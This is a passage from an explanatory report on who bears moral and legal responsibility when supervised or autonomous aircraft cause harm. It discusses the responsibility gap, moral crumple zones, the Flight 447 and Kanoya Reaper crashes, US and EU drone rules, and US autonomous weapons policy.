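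EASA also warns that more reliable AI will encourage people to rely on it without understanding its limits, which makes errors more likely when it fails. Some of its proposed solutions go well beyond the evidence. Under one objective, software would detect the user's poor decisions in urgent situations, perhaps from stress in the voice. Such a system would raise false alarms when the pilot is least able to deal with them. Under another, the software would automatically change how it communicates, which could confuse a pilot who expects a message on the screen and hears it instead.

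The guidance is still in development, and the 2024 paper describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed. In November 2025 EASA formally proposed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft third version of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, in which the person may be remote or absent. This addition matters for drones because the 2024 paper gives a ground operator managing several aircraft as an example of Level 3 but leaves the detailed guidance for later.

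In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. That is the right question, but the 2024 objectives on teamwork give designers few numbers to help answer it. For example, they call for "sufficient time" to act but don't specify what share of crews must succeed in that time. A manufacturer could test crews on its aircraft's most likely failures when they expect a normal flight, and report how many recover.

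## Who is morally responsible when a supervised aircraft causes harm?

Several people usually share the responsibility. Operators are responsible for mistakes they had a fair chance to avoid, and designers, managers and commanders are responsible for hazards they knew about and left operators to handle. Responsibility is hard to assign when an operator made a real mistake that better equipment would have made harmless.

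### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame, going back to Aristotle, hold that a person is to blame only if they had some control over what happened and either knew what they were doing or had a fair chance to find out. A remote pilot has no control if a lost link keeps commands from reaching the aircraft, and has no fair chance to know its altitude if the display is wrong and nothing else on the screens contradicts it.

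Ignorance is not always an excuse. A pilot who never read the lost-link procedure may not know what the aircraft will do when the link returns, but is to blame for not knowing. Distance does not excuse a careless decision either, though it may explain one if screens act as a "moral buffer", as Cummings suggests.

Both conditions come in degrees. Someone with a minute to act and a clear warning deserves more blame for an error than someone with five seconds and an ambiguous warning.

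Blame is also separate from a duty to explain, compensate or repair. A company can owe an accident's victims money and their families an explanation even if nobody in it behaved badly. Air France paid families €17,500 per victim in 2009, the year Flight 447 crashed, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). No court convicted anyone until May 2026, when the Paris court of appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) found the airline and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. That is less than €1,000 per death, so the fine serves to condemn the company but does almost nothing to make up for the loss.

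### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines can cause harm for which nobody meets both conditions. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues for this in five steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could control the outcome.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this test. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for its normal behaviour. The manufacturer answers if it does something else.
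3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour. Its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do, and its operator often cannot check or correct it in time.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what the machine has learned to do.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so the gap will keep growing.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

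Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a related argument about weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should stand trial:

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Anything less treats the enemy "like vermin".
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if its choice came from what it had learned and not from their code.
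3. The commander cannot fairly answer if the weapon really chose the target itself.
4. The machine cannot answer, because punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such a weapon.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack avoids the problem for now, but expects armed forces to drop the requirement as combat gets faster and enemies target data links. Approval may not be enough even today. If software labels the objects on a fighter pilot's display as friend or foe, and the pilot has no time to check the labels, the pilot makes the final decision without knowing whether the target is an enemy.

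Matthias's third step does not apply to the Reaper accidents described earlier. When a Reaper loses its link, it follows fixed rules, and its engineers can work out in advance what it will do. The argument applies better to software that learns, which future combat aircraft may use.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that whoever sends the machine out is responsible, because they can know it is unpredictable and decide not to use it, even if nobody can predict what it will do on a particular day. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that land off target, but does not accept it for weapons that pick their own targets. An officer can still be responsible for taking the risk without being responsible for which target the weapon picked. This argument is strongest when the risk was unreasonable. If the officer insisted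 on thorough testing and the failure was still a complete surprise, they may deserve little blame.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's idea of the machine is incoherent. If a weapon really makes decisions, it is odd to say it isn't responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the decisions belong to the people who built it and sent it out. Sparrow replies that child soldiers are in this position, because they choose what to do without fully understanding its moral importance. The comparison is good, but it also helps Sparrow's critics, since most people readily blame a commander who sends children into battle.

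Responsibility can also be shared. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already offers a way to divide it. The danger is that so many people contribute to a failure that it becomes hard to identify anyone responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands.

Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a "blank check". If a general did this, victims would have someone to demand answers from, and the general would have a strong reason to have the weapon tested. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, so the proposal is better at establishing who must answer for harm than who is to blame for it.

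Some apparent gaps in responsibility are ordinary accidents. Matthias describes a technician who loses a remotely driven vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. Sparrow also accepts that some deaths in war are accidents, and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. Before calling a crash an accident in this sense, investigators need to check whether anyone had good reason to expect it.

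### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had too little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest to the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The idea grew out of research by Elish and Tim Hwang on the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. Automation took over more of the flying, but US rules continued to make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Certification also shifts blame to the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the pilot cannot make sense of the situation in that time, only the pilot has officially failed.

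Flight 447 is one of Elish's main examples. American journalists focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control" and mentioned only lower in their articles that Airbus already knew the airspeed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news before anyone has examined the design.

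Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common it is. French courts later took a very different view of Flight 447. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The appeal court reversed the acquittals and rejected the argument that only the pilots' errors caused the crash, according to its summary, *Les fautes retenues* (2026).

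The court found that Airbus had underestimated the danger of losing airspeed readings, had been slow to warn airlines and had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident. Airbus rated the failure "major" instead of "hazardous", and Boeing later also rated mistaken activation of MCAS "major". Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and had not acted properly on its own crews' reports of iced sensors in 2008 and 2009. Morally, it matters that both companies knew of the hazard and had months to reduce it, while the pilots had less than four and a half minutes to respond.

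DW reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes too far as a moral judgement. The pilots were badly prepared, but one of them raised the nose when the aircraft needed it lowered. According to the court's summary, the companies' faults contributed indirectly, so the pilots may have contributed too. Airbus (2026) announced that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases.

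### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that people tend to blame the human operator even without misleading news coverage. Most of this research concerns cars. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about invented crashes in which a human and a computer shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or computer. When both made errors, participants blamed the human more.

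In 2022 Niek Beckers and colleagues found that people mainly blamed the driver when a partly automated car crashed, even though they recognised that the automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash. This is close to what Elish describes.

The way a machine is described can also affect how people assign blame. Caleb Furlough and colleagues reported in 2021 that people blamed robots described as autonomous nearly as much as they blamed humans, and blamed other robots much less. Whether a company calls its aircraft "autonomous" or "remotely piloted" after a crash could therefore affect how much people blame the pilot.

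In surveys published in 2019, Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a missile strike that might prevent a terrorist attack but could kill a child. Respondents thought a human drone pilot and an artificial agent should make the same choice, but blamed them differently for making it, apparently because they saw the pilot as more bound by the chain of command. These surveys concerned a deliberate decision, so they provide little evidence about how people would judge a pilot who fails to take over in time.

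The car results might not apply to drones. People may expect more of a trained pilot than of an ordinary driver, and accident investigators know far more about a crash than someone who reads one paragraph about it. Researchers could give investigators and ordinary people the facts of a real drone accident and vary only the time the pilot had to react, from four seconds to a minute. If they blamed the pilot as much with four seconds as with a minute, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone.

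### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Being in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

*Tracking* means that the whole system, including its operators, responds to the right human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander would not attack a building with children in it, the system must be able to detect children and must not attack when they are present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow. It was mostly right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

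Tracking can fail even when people make every decision. At Uruzgan, the Predator crew would have reached the same conclusion whether or not they saw rifles.

*Tracing* means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designed or used the system, understands what it can do, and understands that others may fairly hold them to account for what it does. This person need not have been in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots who could have checked their equipment but didn't may be responsible if it later leaves them unable to avoid a collision. But pilots have to rely on engineers and mechanics for much of that checking, and if one of them fails, responsibility may trace back to that person.

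These conditions are more useful for finding failures of control than for dividing blame. Tracing requires only one suitable person, so an organisation could meet it by naming one well-informed pilot and ignoring everyone else. Tracking depends on whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this is a moral question people may answer differently.

### Who was responsible at Kanoya?

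The Reaper at Kanoya crashed after its engine dropped to idle when the link came back during a go-around. The crash hurt nobody but destroyed the $21.5 million aircraft.

Tracking worked while the link was down, because the software flew the aircraft away from the ground, as everyone involved would have wanted. It failed when the link returned and the system followed the throttle lever, which the pilot had set to idle 18 seconds earlier to stop on the runway. The lever's position usually matches what the pilot wants, but the aircraft was now in the air, and nobody had any reason to want idle power.

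Tracing leads to several groups of people:

| | What they could have done | What they knew or could have known | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and sensor operator | Match the throttle or switch off the transmitter | The link failed often, and their briefing covered both responses | 15 seconds, then four more before the stall |
| Designers | Keep the software in control until the settings agreed | Mismatched levers had already caused crashes | Years |
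| Maintainers | Find the damaged antenna cable | Crews kept reporting link faults, but the equipment passed its checks | Ten days |
| Commanders | Stop flights until the link was reliable, or provide more staff | Link problems were a daily occurrence | Weeks |

There is a good case for blaming the crew. According to the U.S. Air Force, they had experienced link problems every day of their deployment, and crews discussed lost-link emergencies before each flight. The pilot had more than 1,500 hours on the Reaper and was qualified to teach others. The crew were less than two hours into a six-hour shift. Most importantly, they could have responded correctly without recognising the lost-link logic, because they knew the aircraft was going around. The standard procedure for any go-around is for the pilot to apply full throttle and the sensor operator to check it. Neither did so in the 15 seconds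 before the link returned.

One reason not to blame the crew is how strange those seconds were. The pilot had landed normally and correctly moved the throttle to idle when the aircraft took off again by itself. The crew got no feedback about the lever while the software had the engine at full power. Control then returned to the pilot automatically, whether or not they were ready, and the aircraft stalled four seconds later. Daily link failures may also have made the warning seem routine.

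The briefed procedure is evidence for both sides. It shows that the crew had been told what to do, but also that the people running the operation knew a returning link could cut the engine. They relied on each crew to remember a lever while dealing with a surprise.

The crew would be more to blame if they had understood the warning and disregarded it than if they had misunderstood it but, judging by the board's own account, a misunderstanding is more likely.

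On balance, the crew deserve some blame but not much. They missed a step they knew and had a fair chance to take, but nothing suggests they were reckless. They were also unlucky. If the link had stayed down another minute, the software would probably have taken the aircraft to a safer height with the throttle still at idle, leaving more room to recover when the link returned. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this *moral luck*. Their mistake would have been the same either way, so it is hard to see why they deserve more blame because the link came back early.

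The designers and commanders bear more responsibility for the fact that such a small mistake could destroy the aircraft. The station gave no clear warning that the engine was about to go to idle. Designers can reply that a pilot who was landing by hand may urgently need control back when the link returns, but that doesn't explain the lack of a warning. Commanders can reply that the equipment kept passing its checks, but when a link fails every day and still passes, the checks are probably missing something. On 21 August, the day before the crash, someone reported that an antenna was turning too slowly and causing lost links, and that antenna also passed its checks.

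The board did not name the design of the lost-link logic or the decision to keep flying as a cause. The pilot was also acting as their own operations supervisor because of low staffing, but the board found no evidence that this contributed. It listed the loss of the link as the first cause, ahead of the crew's error, so Kanoya is at most a partial example of a moral crumple zone.

### Should responsibility follow the power to prevent harm?

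One attractive principle is that whoever had the most power to prevent a harm should be the most responsible for it. This would protect operators who had almost no chance to act. It would also close many supposed gaps in responsibility, because somebody could nearly always have done something to prevent the harm.

Taken literally, the principle makes too many people blameworthy. The head of the Air Force could prevent every Reaper crash by grounding the fleet, but is not to blame for every crash, because grounding it would mean giving up far too much. The principle also leaves out what people know and what their jobs require. A technician who could have prevented the Kanoya crash by swapping one cable did nothing wrong if they had no reason to suspect that cable. A visitor and a sensor operator both behave badly if they see the throttle in the wrong position and say nothing, but the operator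 behaves worse because checking it is their duty.

People are responsible for a harm to the extent that they had a reasonable chance to prevent it, reason to know about it and a duty to act.

The answer also depends on whether you are asking about one crash or many. Suppose the link drops and returns during 500 landings a year, and crews match the throttle in 98% of them. If every mismatch causes a crash, ten aircraft crash each year. Each crew could have saved its aircraft, so it may be fair to blame each a little. But replacing the crews would achieve almost nothing, because equally good crews would also forget about 2% of the time. A change to the control station that caught nine out of ten mismatches would prevent nine crashes a year. If the designers knew this and could make the change cheaply, they would be more responsible for the yearly losses than any one crew.

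Crews do not become less responsible when designers become more so. If either a careful crew or a better control station would have prevented a crash, both the crew and the designers may be fully answerable for their own failure. Responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided between them, and treating it as one encourages a company to defend itself by blaming the pilot.

The principle is most useful before an accident, when hindsight cannot distort it. An organisation can list the failures it expects, name the person it relies on to stop each one, and check that this person has the information, controls and time to do so. In the Kanoya case, where the link returned during a go-around, that person would have been the pilot, who had four seconds to act once the engine went to idle.

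## Whom do aviation and weapons rules hold responsible?

Aviation rules mainly hold the pilot in command responsible for a flight, even when software is flying the aircraft. A proposed US rule would give that responsibility to a company supervisor for many drone flights beyond the operator's sight. In war, commanders and operators are responsible for how they use force, but killing civilians through an honest mistake is usually not a crime. An accident board's finding of "pilot error" is not a legal verdict on the pilot.

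### The pilot in command

Under US rules, the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any flight rule as far as necessary, for example by leaving an assigned route. The international rules of the air are similar and apply whether or not the pilot in command is handling the controls. Switching on an autopilot therefore does not transfer responsibility to its manufacturer.

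Final authority gives the pilot in command the last word during the flight, but others can still be at fault. A US airline is responsible for operational control of its flights, and regulators can penalise it for poor training or maintenance. Airlines also employ dispatchers, who plan flights and follow their progress from the ground. An FAA proposal from May 2026 in the Federal Register describes dispatchers as sharing "joint responsibility" with the pilot in command. Aviation law already divided responsibility for a flight between people in the air and on the ground before drones became common.

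### Small drones under Part 107

Part 107 is the main set of US rules for commercial drones weighing less than 55 pounds. It gives the remote pilot the same final authority as a pilot on board. eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* requires every flight to have a remote pilot in command who can direct the aircraft well enough to keep it within the rules.

The remote pilot must also ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if they lose control of it "for any reason". This requires them to fly where a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone, so a pilot who hovers a heavy drone over a crowd may breach the duty even if the drone works perfectly. The pilot does not have to prevent every failure, and may have fully met the duty if a faulty antenna brings the drone down in an empty field.

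One person may not act as remote pilot for more than one drone at a time, as Rupprecht Law notes. The FAA can waive this limit, and does so for light shows in which one pilot launches hundreds of drones. The pilot still has final authority over all of them, and therefore remains legally responsible for each one, even though rescuing any single drone becomes harder as the fleet grows.

Courts do not necessarily excuse a pilot who relied on automation. In January 2025, during the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, Peter Akemann flew his drone more than a mile, lost sight of it and hit the wing of a firefighting plane with two people on board. His lawyers said he had relied on the drone's geofencing, software meant to keep it out of restricted areas, and that the software had failed. He pleaded guilty to a federal misdemeanour, unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft. The failure may have made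 him less blameworthy, but he could have checked the airspace restrictions and kept the drone in sight without the software.

### Is Part 108 in force?

Part 108, the proposed US rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, was still not final in early December 2026. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August 2025. The agency then missed the deadline of 2 April 2026 that an executive order set for the final rule (DLA Piper, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework*, 2025) and the deadline of 7 December that Congress set. On 8 December the rule was still with the White House office that reviews regulations, which had held it since July (Ryan, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

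Until a final rule takes effect, companies need waivers, exemptions or other special approvals to fly beyond sight. The final text may also differ from the proposal, which divides the work like this:

| Who | Main duties under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Operator, usually a company | Get approval for the area; employ qualified staff; plan for lost communications; keep records |
| Operations supervisor | Take charge of overall safety, compliance and training |
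| Flight coordinator | Oversee the aircraft during flight and intervene if necessary |
| Manufacturer | Declare that the aircraft meets accepted standards; publish its limits, including how many aircraft one coordinator may oversee |

Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the specific drone model, according to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide by the training company Pilot Institute. The coordinator would have simpler controls than a traditional pilot because the software would do most of the flying.

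### Would the company replace the pilot?

Under the proposal, the operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones, according to the wording that Pilot Institute quotes. This is nearly the same language as for a pilot in command. DLA Piper describes the proposal as a "corporate responsibility model", in which the company, not an individual, has primary responsibility for safety, but this is only partly right because the proposal would still name an individual.

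Unlike a pilot, however, the supervisor would not directly control any of the drones, and a company with a package delivery permit could have up to 100 active at once. It makes sense to hold the supervisor responsible for weak training or bad procedures, which they have months to improve, but much less sense to hold them responsible for an alert that a coordinator missed ten minutes ago.

Suppose a coordinator misses an alert about a failing drone because they are watching 20 others. The supervisor approved the training, the company set the staffing, and the manufacturer said that one person could oversee that many. The proposal gives all four duties but no formula for dividing responsibility when several of them fail together. A supervisor with no say over the budget or the number of flights could become a new moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a staffing decision made by their superiors.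 The title of "final authority" would protect the supervisor only if the company really let them stop flights.

The FAA often punishes pilots by suspending or revoking their certificates. It could not do this to a coordinator without a pilot certificate, so it would have to seek a fine or act against the company's permit or operating certificate. This would probably put more of the pressure on the company, even though the rule names a supervisor.

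Investigators could more easily trace who did what. Companies would have to record which staff they assigned to each flight, and report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication. These reports would include some failures that hurt nobody, which ordinary accident records leave out.

The FAA justifies the change by saying that automation is already reducing the pilot's role. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the industry relies on technology partly because no responsible person is on board. This is a good argument for making drones able to fly safely by themselves, but it doesn't show that the people overseeing them need less knowledge of flying, since they will mostly step in when the automation has failed.

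### Who has to get out of the way?

The proposal would also change who has to avoid a collision. At present, small drones give way to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in some low-altitude airspace. Crewed aircraft would keep priority near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas.

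AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots, opposes this change. It wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not the aircraft broadcasts its position. The argument for this is strong because a helicopter pilot may have no realistic chance of seeing a small drone in time, and the rule would still put the pilot at fault. Defenders can reply that the pilot could have bought a broadcasting device, but the proposal would also affect aircraft whose equipment had just failed. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026, so they may change.

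### The European categories

The European Union has had common drone rules since 31 December 2020. They sort flights by risk, not by whether the flight is commercial:

| Category | Typical flight | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A drone under 25 kg, within sight and no higher than 120 metres | No permission for each operation |
| Specific | A flight beyond sight, or outside other limits of the open category | Usually an authorisation that rests on a risk assessment; a declaration is enough for some standard operations |
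| Certified | Carrying passengers, or flying a large drone over crowds | A certified aircraft and operator, and a licensed pilot where there is one |

The rules distinguish the operator, who may be a person or a company, from the remote pilot, who must be a person. In the specific category, the operator has to develop procedures, train staff and designate a remote pilot for each flight. The pilot must stay within the authorisation and stop the flight if it becomes dangerous.

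European law also covers autonomous operations, which it defines as those in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The open category does not allow them, but the specific and certified categories can. An operator in the specific category must then assign the pilot's duties to other people or parts of the organisation. This rule is more explicit than Part 107, which only requires somebody who can direct the aircraft. It also makes the safety of an autonomous flight depend heavily on whether the authority examines the assignment of duties properly before approving it.

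Separate EU rules govern compensation. A new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. If a defective update makes a drone fall on somebody, the victim may therefore have a claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. They would still have to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, although courts can presume some of these in difficult technical cases.

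### International standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that governments put into their own law. Its standards for remote pilot licences became applicable on 3 November 2022. Those for the aircraft, their control links and their operators followed on 26 November 2026.

These standards keep the traditional structure, with a remote pilot in command and an operator who answers to a national authority. They are mainly for larger aircraft that cross borders and share airspace with airliners. They don't cover most small delivery drones, or aircraft that leave a pilot no way to intervene. Under a 1944 treaty, a pilotless aircraft also needs special permission from any foreign country it flies over.

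A country may not have working rules in place on the date an ICAO standard becomes "applicable". Governments can also notify ICAO that their own law differs from a standard. A company planning a flight between two countries therefore has to check both countries' rules as well as ICAO's.

### What does US policy on autonomous weapons require?

The civil rules do not cover when a military pilot may attack. US policy on autonomous weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

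The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A collaborative combat aircraft is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if a fighter pilot tells it to attack one particular jet, and as an autonomous one if its software chooses which jets to attack. The boundary is less clear if the pilot orders the drone to attack "the hostile aircraft in that area", because the pilot has selected a group but the drone may decide which aircraft belong to it.

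Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Weapons must be tested under realistic conditions, and trained operators must be able to understand their controls. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or request further instructions from an operator.

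The original 2012 version also barred an uncrewed aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets for itself if it lost contact. This rule would not stop the aircraft from attacking a target that an operator had already selected by mistake.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning in the directive, and US officials have defended this as deliberate flexibility. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas a crew planning an attack on a building may have days. A single rule for both would either take the ship's crew too long to follow or require too little oversight of the planned attack.

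The disadvantage is that it is hard to tell when a weapon fails to meet the directive's standard, because the directive does not specify a minimum time for a decision, a maximum number of targets per person or an acceptable rate of mistakes. The number of human approvals is a poor measure of judgement. An operator who approves 20 targets in a minute has an average of three seconds for each. A commander who spends an hour confirming that only enemy warships are in an area, then lets a weapon choose among them for ten minutes, approves only one attack but probably exercises more judgement.

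Requiring human judgement also does little to ensure that the judgement is good. People made every decision at Uruzgan, but the ground commander who cleared the attack never heard the analysts' main doubt.

### Command responsibility

In everyday military usage, commanders are responsible for everything their unit does. A general may remove a commander after a serious accident without showing that the commander committed a crime. *Command responsibility* in international criminal law is much narrower. It can make a commander guilty over crimes by subordinates if:

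1. the commander had effective control over them;
2. the commander knew, or had reason to know, that they were committing crimes or about to do so; and
3. the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have the offenders punished.

The International Criminal Court's treaty, which the United States has not joined, applies a "should have known" standard to military commanders. Both versions require a crime by a subordinate. A commander who orders a crime is guilty more directly, so prosecutors do not need this doctrine.

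Command responsibility usually doesn't apply to an honest mistake, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and an honest mistake usually isn't one. After the Uruzgan strike, the Army disciplined officers but found no breach of the laws of war. People may reasonably think this was too lenient, but command responsibility alone could not have turned those failures into a war crime.

Distance can also make guilt harder to prove. In 2018 the appeals judges of the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties Bemba faced as a "remote commander". A drone commander may be even farther away but often has live video and a direct link to the crew, so the same argument could be much weaker.

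Software fits poorly into the doctrine because it cannot commit a crime. A commander who knowingly sends a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from fighters into a crowded town could face charges of carrying out an indiscriminate attack. If the weapon had passed thorough tests and its failure was a complete surprise, there may be no crime. A commander who carelessly ignored warnings falls between these cases. Discipline is the more likely response there, because US military law can punish neglect of duty even without a war crime.

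### Accident findings are not verdicts

A single crash can lead to four separate processes:

| Process | Main question | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | How can we prevent another accident? | Repairs, new procedures, recommendations |
| Discipline | Did this person fail in their duties? | Retraining, a reprimand or loss of flying status |
| Civil case | Who has to compensate the victim? | Damages |
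| Criminal case | Has the prosecution proved a crime beyond reasonable doubt? | A fine or imprisonment |

The Air Force can hold two investigations of a serious accident. In the first, a safety board looks for ways to prevent a repeat, and can promise some witnesses confidentiality so that they will speak freely. In the second, an accident board produces a public report and preserves evidence for lawsuits, claims and discipline. The board for the Kanoya crash was an accident board. It began work in June 2024, ten months after the crash, and finished in May 2025.

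The board stated its causes by "a preponderance of the evidence", meaning it thought them more likely than not. US civil courts normally use the same standard, but the U.S. Air Force report cites a federal law that bars the investigator's opinion on causes from evidence in any civil or criminal proceeding over the accident. The opinion also does not count as an admission of liability by the government or the crew.

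That law covers the opinion but not every fact behind it. A lawyer could still try to use the cockpit recording or the antenna records, and ask an independent expert what caused the crash. Its wording also lets commanders consider the opinion when they decide whether to reprimand someone. The law keeps a court from treating one officer's conclusion as proof against the crew, but an injured person may have to pay experts to establish the cause again.

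A cause is also different from legal fault. The first cause the board named at Kanoya was the loss of the uplink, which does not by itself show that anyone was negligent. A court would have to decide whether a particular person or company should have found the damaged cable or designed the system differently. Similarly, courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on probable cause in civil suits for damages, although they can admit its investigators' factual reports.

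### Who pays for a faulty military aircraft?

An employer is usually liable if an employee's negligence at work injures someone. Even without Part 108, a delivery company could therefore have to pay for a remote pilot's mistake today. The victim might also sue the manufacturer over a defect.

People harmed by military aircraft have fewer legal options. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash. His family argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The US Supreme Court held that a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about dangers that only the contractor knew of.

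This protects a company from paying for a choice the military made. But it can also protect a company whose poor design the military approved without fully understanding how crews would use it. For a control station like the one at Kanoya, a court would ask who specified that the engine should follow the throttle lever when the link came back, and what the manufacturer had told the Air Force about the danger.

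Suing the government instead may not work. US law generally excludes claims over combat activities in wartime, injuries in foreign countries, and many policy decisions. Members of the armed forces usually cannot sue for injuries that arise from their service. The government can still pay compensation through other schemes, but then a court may never decide who was at fault.
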